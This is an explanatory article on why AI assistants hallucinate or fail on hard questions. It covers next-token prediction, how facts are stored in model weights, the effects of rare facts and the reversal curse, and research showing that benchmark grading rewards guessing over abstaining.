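# Why AI assistants fail on questions without easy answers, and the limits of knowledge fixed at training

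## What does an assistant draw on when it answers a question?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Many people now ask assistants questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and assistants handle most everyday questions well. Errors are more likely when the fact is obscure or has changed, when the question is flawed, or when nobody knows the answer. The way the program produces text explains much of this pattern.

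### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For Claude, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*.

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of Australia is", the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. As an illustration, "Canberra" might get 0.95, "Sydney" 0.03 and thousands of other tokens tiny amounts. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, a loop the machine-learning writer Raschka also describes. If it picks "Canberra", the next run will probably produce a full stop, which completes the sentence. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of such steps, and each token depends on all the text before it.

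The software can pick a token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most probable token, while at a higher one it occasionally picks a less probable one such as "Sydney". This is one reason the same question, asked twice, can get two different answers.

The probabilities come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed. It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. The penalty for each prediction is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the actual token. If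 the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.95, the penalty is about 0.05; at 0.01, it is about 4.6. As Raschka points out, next-token prediction teaches a model the patterns of its training text but gives it no direct labels for factual correctness.

A model with only pretraining makes a poor assistant. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that accounts of language models often stop at this stage, which is only one of several. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives two versions of the same small model one prompt: "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The version with only pretraining continues the text as if it came from the middle of a document, because it has not been trained to treat the prompt as one side of a conversation.

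The stages after pretraining, together called post-training, teach the model to give helpful replies. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence. The developer first trains the model on example answers, so that it follows instructions. Next, people rank candidate answers to the same prompt, and training shifts the model towards answers like the ones they preferred. More recently, developers have added tasks that a computer can grade, such as mathematics problems with a known result. Each stage changes the weights again. The final model still predicts one token at a time, but the tokens it predicts as likely are now those of a helpful reply.

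### Weights and context

An assistant's training is over before a user asks it a question, and the conversation does not change its weights. Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the knowledge in the weights "parametric memory" and describes the facts in it as a side effect of learning to predict text. The training data contains no text from after a date called the training cutoff. If the cutoff fell in March, the weights contain no result for an election held in April.

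The other source is the context, which is all the text the model can read while it answers. It includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in and any pages a search tool has fetched. Anthropic's glossary compares it to a working memory. Anthropic's current flagship models can take up to a million tokens of context, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a long conversation nears the limit, the application has the model write a summary to replace the original exchange, and details can be lost.

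The model computes each next token from all the text in its context, so a news report that names the winner of the April election raises the probability of that name in the answer. This works the same way whether the user pasted the report or a search tool found it. Finding documents and adding them to the context before the model answers is called retrieval. An assistant that appears to remember its users also relies on context. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, a user states a preference on Tuesday and the assistant writes a note. On Thursday, the application adds the note to a new conversation before the user's first message, without any change to the model's weights.

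An assistant therefore has two sources, its weights and its context, and only the context can receive new information while the assistant answers. A developer can train the model further and release a new version, but that doesn't help the person asking today.

### Hallucination, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a plausible false statement presented as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the paper, and his colleagues asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. It gave three different titles, all wrong. When asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also all wrong. Each answer had the right form, a dissertation-like title or a real day of the year, and a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it.

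The alternative to a wrong answer is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues count any response that refrains from answering directly, whether it admits ignorance, states uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable. A reply that answers only part of the question can also qualify. In their example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight. A 10-kilogram dog would need 50 milligrams and a 30-kilogram dog 150, so a good assistant asks for the weight. Abstention is different from refusing to help with something dangerous, where the assistant may well have the answer but withholds it as a matter of policy.

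An assistant can express degrees of confidence between a flat answer and an abstention, and calibration is how closely that stated confidence matches how often it is right. If an assistant says it is "70% sure" of each of a hundred claims, it is well calibrated if seventy are true and overconfident if only fifty are. Good calibration doesn't require accuracy. Someone who guesses that a stranger's birthday is September 10, and puts the chance at 1 in 365, is perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong. OpenAI gives a related example, in which a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

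OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, ranks an assistant's possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company clarified what models should do about false or unsupported premises, and in October it regrouped the guidance around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the October version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice.

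In that ranking, saying "I don't know" is better than a wrong answer but worse than a right one, even a hesitant one, so an assistant that said it in response to every hard question would do badly. How it should respond instead depends on why the question is hard.

### Four kinds of hard question

Some questions are hard only because few texts contain the answer. One example is the title of Kalai's dissertation. A careful librarian would look it up in a library catalogue or, without one, say so and tell the reader where to look. OpenAI gives two examples that use MD5 hashes. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters that a fixed procedure computes from any piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web in programming tutorials, so a model can reproduce it from its weights, and OpenAI accepts a direct answer. The hash of "gremlin" is just as definite but appears much less often,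 so OpenAI wants the assistant to say that it is not sure and recommend a tool that computes hashes. A user cannot tell from the wording of the two questions which one the assistant can answer from memory.

Other facts were common enough in the training text for the model to learn but have changed since the cutoff, so the weights hold an outdated answer. Asked for the population of Paraguay, an assistant could give the 2022 census count, 6,109,644, as the current figure. OpenAI treats that as a fault because the number is probably out of date. In its example of a good reply, the assistant searches the web and reports an estimate of 6,972,807, dated January 2025. The larger figure is an estimate based on United Nations data and the smaller one is a census count, so the 14% difference is not all population growth, and a careful demographer would name the source as well as the date. If the assistant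 cannot search, the next best reply is the last figure it has, with its date and a warning. That is good enough for a population but much less useful for the holder of a political office, where an old answer may be completely wrong.

Looking things up does not help with the dog's dose, because the missing fact has to come from the owner. The question is underspecified, meaning that it lacks a detail on which the answer depends. The natural reply is to ask for that detail, but an extra question can be a nuisance. A user who asks about popular colleges in Rochester probably means Rochester, New York, and OpenAI would have the assistant list the colleges there, state the assumption and offer to start again if the user meant another Rochester. If a user asks for the roster of "the Giants", OpenAI prefers that the assistant ask which team they mean, since baseball teams in San Francisco and Tokyo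 and a football team in New York all use the name. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong assumption could do compared with the nuisance of an extra question. A wrong assumption about a drug dose could do serious harm, so the assistant should ask.

A question can also rest on a false premise, an untrue assumption built into the question. An example is "In what year did Einstein win the Nobel Prize for relativity?" Einstein received the physics prize for 1921, but the committee singled out the law of the photoelectric effect, not relativity. Answering only "1921" would give the right date but leave the mistake uncorrected, and "I don't know" would be no better. A physicist would correct the premise and then give the year, since that is evidently what the person wanted.

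The last kind of question is one that nobody can settle, or on which informed people disagree. If a user asks who first rode a horse, the right reply is "nobody knows", which is a claim about the world and gives the user more information than "I don't know". An archaeologist could add that it happened before written records and roughly where riding began. Questions about the future can be answered more precisely, with a probability. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given day next June, but if it rained on that date in six of the past thirty years, a forecaster can answer "about 20%". OpenAI's guidance, however, is that its models should by default express doubt in ordinary words and give percentages only when asked. That reads more naturally but is less precise, because "it might rain" fits a 20% chance and a 60% chance equally well.

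A probability is of little use when people disagree about values. OpenAI's example of a good reply to the question of whether taxes on the wealthy should rise gives the case for (revenue for public services, fairness) and the case against (less investment, capital moving abroad), and leaves the judgement to the user. A good economist would do much the same, but would also identify the parts that evidence can address, such as how much money an earlier tax rise brought in. Disagreement alone doesn't justify this treatment. Some people believe that the Earth is flat, but OpenAI still wants the assistant to answer that question plainly, based on the evidence.

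A real question can belong to more than one of these kinds, and Kirichenko and colleagues say the same of their own, finer division into six. The Giants question leaves the team unspecified, and any team's roster changes from month to month, so the assistant still has to look up the players after the user names the team. A question can also change from one kind to another over time. If mathematicians solve a famous open problem after the training cutoff, an assistant that relies on its weights will keep reporting that nobody has the answer, which will sound suitably modest but be out of date.

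## How does a model reproduce what it was trained on?

A language model computes every answer from its context and its weights, which often number in the billions. It contains no searchable list of facts. Researchers have partly worked out how this computation gets from a name to a fact, mostly by disrupting small models at chosen points and measuring which answers get worse.

### From a name to a fact

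Nearly all current assistants run on a type of model known as a transformer. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion weights, has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per token. In every layer, two components each add an update to each token's vector:

new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

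The attention component brings information from earlier tokens into the current token's vector, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes its probabilities for the next token from the vector at the final position alone. A fact about a name earlier in the sentence can therefore influence the answer only if attention carries it to that position.

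In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls such facts. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They first ran the prompt normally and recorded every vector. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the name "The Space Needle". Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Next, they kept the noise but put back one of the original vectors to see how much of the lost probability this restored. A single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, restored 8.7 points. When they tested MLP and attention updates separately at that token, MLP updates restored up to 6.6 points and attention updates only 1.6.

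Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced the rest of the route in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. In their example, "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is ownership and the answer is "Apple". They describe three steps:

1. In the early and middle layers, the MLPs add information about Beats Music to the vector at the last token of its name.
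2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the final position.
3. In the upper layers, attention at the final position draws the fitting attribute out of the subject's vector, and "Apple" becomes the most probable next token.

Converting the subject's vector into its highest-scoring tokens showed what it held. For "Iron Man", these tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". By the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early MLP layers in a row cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. The vector holds so many associations that the right answer ranked, on average, only about 1,000th before attention moved it to the top. Attention did this in 68% of the correct predictions, so it is the usual route but not the only one.

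*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simplified example to show how an MLP can store a fact. One artificial neuron becomes active for "Golden Gate Bridge", another stands for "in San Francisco", and a single large weight between them is enough to store the bridge's location. But real models represent far more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over many neurons and each neuron serves many features. Researchers call this superposition, and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) presents its own one-neuron diagram as a simplification for that reason.

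If a layer stores facts in this way, it should be possible to change one. Meng and colleagues treated part of an MLP layer as a matrix *W* that turns a key *k*, representing the subject, into a value *v*, representing what the model recalls about it. They calculated a new matrix *W′* that turns *k* into a value they chose and changes the results for other keys as little as possible. With this method, they made the model place the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. These results are limited evidence of where facts are stored because, as Geva and colleagues point out, another team had changed facts by editing layers other than the ones where tracing had located them.

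Later work has confirmed the account for some models and corrected it for others. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the tracing on Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, and again found a band of layers (3 to 10) where the MLPs mattered much more than attention. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models. The GPT and LLaMA models fitted the original account, but in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs. The four models they discuss in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on the leading closed models because their developers do not release the weights.

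### How much the weights can hold

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how much a model could store in total, using biographies of invented people so that the amount of information in the training text was known exactly. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A birth city chosen at random from 200 contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits, and a birth date contains 16. The place of work adds no bits because the employer determines it, so all the details of one person come to about 47 bits.

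After enough training, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per weight, almost regardless of the models' size and shape. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. That is enough for the details of about 300 million invented people, not counting the space for their names. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it exceeds all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

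The models stored 2 bits per weight only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, though not always in the same words. With 100 appearances, they stored 1 bit per weight. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, they stored only a twentieth as much about facts that appeared 100 times. Marking the useful text, much as a web page carries the name of its site, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

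In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences of tokens instead. Such sequences contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The amount stored rose with the number of sequences, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of bits the computer used for each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not store anything. A similar test with random labels, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), gave only about 0.8 bits per weight. The figure evidently depends on the material and the training as well as on the model.

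| Study | What the model stored | Bits per weight | Total for 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact met 1,000 times | 2 | 14 billion bits |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, each fact met 100 times | 1 | 7 billion bits |
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences of tokens | 3.6 | 25 billion bits |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 | 5.5 billion bits |

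The last column is an extrapolation. Morris and colleagues, for example, measured models with at most 20 million weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) still uses 2 to 4 bits as the working range for real models.

### Common facts and rare ones

A real training collection repeats some facts millions of times and others only once or twice. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how this affects the accuracy of a model's answers. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The count is rough, since only a third of the documents in a sample of 300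 contained enough to answer the question.

People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions don't seem to be harder in themselves. To test the cause directly, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion weights, then trained it again without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and was poor both times on those that had had few.

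The pattern persists in recent models. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. For 16 of the models, with known sizes, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here *P* is the size of the model, *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. If a model scores 0.50 on a topic, then according to the formula a model ten times as large would score about 0.81. If the topic had ten times as many publications, the original model would score only about 0.61. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation. The rest comes from measurement error and other differences between models, such as how their developers trained them.

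The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also had the highest average, 0.85. It scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 1B produced 215 references, of which the checking software could verify 22. Eight of its nine political science references were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. The software came from a company that one of the researchers co-founded, but the other four checked it against human judgements and found no invented references that it had marked as real.

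When a model gets a rare fact wrong, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled in response to the question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave the model an article's text up to where the fact appears, then either let it continue the text or asked it about the fact. If the model was right more than half the time, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the fact without the article, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they asked where Oasis played their first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model had to pass all four questions to count as knowing the fact.

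By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when answering directly. Rarity affected recall far more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited articles and 94.5% of those from the least-visited. It recalled 85% of the stored facts from the popular articles and 63% of those from the obscure ones.

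Many assistants can write intermediate text before they answer, which developers call thinking or reasoning. Models trained to do this used it to recall 40–65% of the facts they had stored but did not recall when answering directly. Each question needed only one fact, so there was little to work out. The intermediate text probably helps by bringing up related names and details, which give the model more of the context in which it learned the fact.

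These results are consistent with the ones on scholarly references because the material differs. Wikipedia is often used as training text, and other websites repeat much of its content. A report on rural schools may appear only a few times in a whole training collection, so the weights may well hold nothing about it.

### Facts that work in one direction

Calderon's group asked about each fact in both directions because a model trained on a fact in one order may fail to recall it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) had shown this in *The Reversal Curse* by training GPT-3 further on invented facts. When the training sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When the sentence put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey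 Through Time*", it almost never could, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one from the training set. Thirty rewordings of each fact did not help, because they all kept the original order.

The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent's name instead, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. Web pages about Tom Cruise that mention his mother are far more common than pages about his mother that mention him.

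The training method explains much of this. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" raises the probability of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" after "Tom Cruise's mother is", but not the probability of "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", because that is a different prediction from a different context. The same models can reverse the sentence when it is in the context, so the difficulty is not one of logic.

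Different training can reduce the problem. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raised a model's success on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. The model had a billion weights. However, *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that methods of this general kind work only if training makes the model predict the first name as well as the second. Its measurements suggest that the model then stores a separate entry for each direction, rather than a single fact that it can use both ways.

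The gap is much smaller in the best recent models. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5, answering without thinking first, recalled 83% of stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With thinking, the difference shrank from 9 points to 2. When the questions were multiple-choice, reversed ones were no harder than those in the original direction for any of the 13 models, so the models had learned some link in both directions. This test was easier than the one with invented facts, though, because the training text may well have contained many of the Wikipedia facts in both orders.

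### Copied text, restated facts and reused methods

"Reproducing the training data" can mean three things, and the evidence for each is different. A model might repeat a text word for word (reciting a national anthem), state a fact in new words (answering a question about the anthem's composer), or apply a method to a new case (writing a new verse in the same metre).

Word-for-word recall depends heavily on repetition. Carlini and colleagues, cited by Smith and colleagues, found that larger models memorise more of their training text and that passages are more likely to be memorised the more often they appear. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a collection of web text, trained models on it, and gave them the first 32 tokens of 64-token passages. Models trained on a very small collection could complete every passage exactly. Models trained on a large enough collection completed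 training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. An exact match therefore doesn't prove copying, since some sentences are easy to predict from their beginning.

Recall of facts depends much less on wording. Calderon's group compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more natural ones, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. The direction of the question and the popularity of the article did affect recall.

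The clearest evidence of how models reproduce methods comes from tracing their answers back to training documents. Retraining a model without a document shows what that document contributed, but doing this for millions of documents would be too expensive. Influence functions instead estimate a document's effect by calculating how a small change in its weighting during training would have altered the model. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied them to two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million training documents.

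For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and each question depended on a largely different set of documents. For mathematical questions, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. The same documents tended to matter for many questions of the same type, and they often showed how to solve them with a formula or code. Influence functions are approximations, and the sample was a small part of the training data, so a document with the answer could have been missed. But that would not explain why the same documents helped with questions that used different numbers.

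### Learned mistakes

Frequent repetition helps only if the repeated statement is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that many people answer wrongly. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Many people believe that it causes arthritis, and a model trained on text that often makes this claim is likely to repeat it. The paper calls such errors imitative falsehoods. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Within a family of models, the larger ones were generally less truthful because they had learned the common misconceptions better.

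Most of the models in that test were only pretrained, which means they were trained to match their training text whether or not it was true. Their scores are weak evidence about current assistants, which developers also train to give accurate answers. But current assistants can still give a common association instead of the right answer.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 500 everyday questions in which such associations conflict with what the question requires. The paper's simplest example asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, since people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed. Each of the 500 questions has two possible answers and contains everything needed to choose the right one. DeepSeek V3.2 chose wrongly on 36%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on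 16%, GPT-5.2 on 9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 4%.

Each question in a larger set of 2,925 described one of two similar scientists and included a detail that ruled out the other. In the researchers' example, the candidates are Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the description says the physicist did not formulate special relativity. The words "special relativity" are still strongly associated with Einstein. When given only the names and the description, the models had error rates from 2.5% to 37%, compared with 50% for guessing. More thinking reduced Claude's rate from 24% to 6% and DeepSeek's from 37% to 11%, but barely changed the rates for GPT and Gemini.

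The researchers also asked about the deciding facts in separate questions. With little thinking, Claude answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those pairs. Depending on the model and setting, 36% to 80% of the errors occurred on pairs for which the model had answered both questions correctly. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the context, the errors almost disappeared, and six of the eight model settings made none. Most of the errors therefore came from failing to recall the right fact when it was needed, not from comparing the two people.

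To explain this, Hu and colleagues propose that the odds of a model giving the tempting answer over the right one depend on how often each association occurred in training. If the tempting one was 20 times as common, it starts with odds of 20 to 1. Their proof assumes that the wording of the question does not shift these odds, which is a strong assumption for models whose output depends on every word in their context. The researchers also could not measure the frequencies, because the companies keep their training data private. They tested one simple version of the idea, that models tend to choose the more famous scientist, but every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They suggest that the tempting answer's advantage comes from specific links, such as a person with a prize or a university. Gemini was used to help write the scientist questions, so its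 low error rate on them is hard to compare with the other models' rates.

### Do models only repeat their data?

A model is far too small to contain its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store about 29 billion bits, or about one bit for every 500 tokens. It has to discard nearly all the wording and keep what helps it predict many texts. In their experiments, models improved on unseen text only after the training text exceeded what they could store. One theory is that a model that can no longer memorise each passage has to find what the passages have in common.

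Models can apply methods they learned in training to new problems, so they do more than repeat their data. A model that has learned how to find a slope can do so for a line that appears in no document, and models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The claim that models only repeat their data is closer to the truth for isolated facts. A model can reword such a fact, but the fact must have appeared in its training data, usually many times, and the model may still fail to recall it when a question asks for it in an unfamiliar way. Adam Kalai's birthday, for example, can't be worked out from his name. If the date is in neither the weights nor the context, the model can only base an answer on what birthdays usually look like.

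## Why does a model guess when it lacks a fact?

A model that lacks Adam Kalai's birthday could reply that it does not know. In one test by OpenAI, an open-source model gave wrong dates even though the prompt asked for an answer only if it knew. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report similar errors from November 2025, when they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude said it was an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none asked where the user had seen the letters.

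Their paper in *Nature* explains such guesses in two parts. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts of this kind, even if every sentence in its training text is true. Post-training could correct this, but developers mostly judge their models with tests on which a guess never scores less than "I don't know".

### Writing a statement and judging one

A model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. To explain why, Kalai and colleagues link writing a valid statement to judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model whose probabilities do not reliably separate valid statements from invalid ones must also write many invalid ones.

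Take all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays. Some are valid, including replies like "I don't know", and the rest are errors. Call the number of valid texts |*V*| and the number of errors |*E*|. Now set a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text, all of them valid, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can serve as the judge, because it gives every text a probability. If the probability is above 1/|*E*|, the text counts as valid, and otherwise as an error. Theorem 1 of the paper then states:

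share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × (share of items it misjudges) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the model and the training text in how much of their probability falls on texts above the cut-off.

The proof covers two kinds of misjudgement. The first is a false text above the cut-off. Such a text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, so its share of the model's output is more than twice its share of the test. The second is a true text below the cut-off. If such texts make up 30% of the training text, they make up 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also writes texts from below the cut-off 30% of the time. True texts below the cut-off can make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of all its output, since each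 has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so the rest of that 30% must be false.

A version of the theorem for questions and answers, applied to birthdays, gives a minimum error rate close to that of random guessing. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If a person's birthday never appeared in training, no method can tell whether a given date is right more reliably than a coin toss. With δ at zero, and training text that always gives a date, the minimum error rate is 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%. A random date is wrong 364 times in 365, or 99.7% of the time.

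Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too little probability to the texts above the cut-off, training would push those probabilities up, because scaling them up would lower the model's average penalty. A small δ is a form of calibration, but it concerns the probabilities of texts, not the confidence that an assistant expresses in words. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be very large, because ordinary text does not look like that.

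### Facts that appear only once

How many facts will a model lack? A birdwatcher faces a similar question. Suppose she records 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species that appear only once in her notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species she has not yet recorded is then roughly 200 in 1,000, or 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to facts. They call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and the singleton rate *s* is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, *N*. Their Theorem 3 gives this bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

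error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays, |*E*| is 364. Suppose that a fifth of the training examples give a birthday that appears nowhere else, and that δ is zero. The size of the training set then makes a large difference to what the theorem guarantees:

| Training examples | Correction for sample size | Lowest possible error rate | Error rate that some calibrated model achieves |
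|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% | 21.2% or less |
| 1 billion | 0.005 | 18.9% | 20.0% or less |

The short version of the paper's result is that a model should get at least 20% of such birthdays wrong. This bound leaves out corrections that hardly matter with a billion examples but reduce it by more than half with a million.

The last column comes from the second half of the theorem. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, constructs a model that remembers every birthday in its training data, including the singletons, which appeared only once. This model makes errors only about people whose birthdays never appeared. The number of singletons indicates how many birthdays are missing from the data, not which ones the model gets wrong.

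The same construction shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text would not solve the problem. Suppose that in this text, people asked for someone's birthday give a date 90% of the time and say "I don't know" the other 10%. Asked for a birthday it never saw in training, a calibrated model will also say "I don't know" 10% of the time and pick a random date the other 90%. It has learned how often people abstain, but that depended on what those people knew, which differs from what the model knows.

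The theorem assumes a simplified world in which the training text contains no errors, each fact has only one wording, and the right answers are random and independent of one another, so no pattern helps predict them. It also assumes that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the training text contains falsehoods or states facts in several ways. They cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) that largely confirm the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

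Calderon's group found that real models also fail to recall many facts stored in their weights. The singleton bound counts only missing facts, so it can be well below the true error rate.

Models have often invented references, even though few titles should be singletons. Authors publicise their work, so a title usually appears several times, on a personal page, in a CV and in other papers' reference lists. With a low singleton rate, the theorem predicts few errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the kind of model is at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is plausible, but it does not follow from the singleton theorem. It would also fit the results of Smith and colleagues, whose smallest model produced mostly unverifiable references even on well-covered topics.

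The paper has a separate theorem for models that cannot represent a pattern. Its example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of", so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. Current models make a milder version of this mistake when they count letters, because they process text as tokens rather than individual letters.

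### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

The explanation so far applies to a model that has only been pretrained. Developers then use many partly effective methods to make it more truthful, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models undermines those methods.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an abstention earns nothing, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the model has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, guessing would earn about 27 points on average, compared with zero for abstaining.

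Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its grading instructions gave 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations, so a reply that invents an answer could still outscore one that admits uncertainty.

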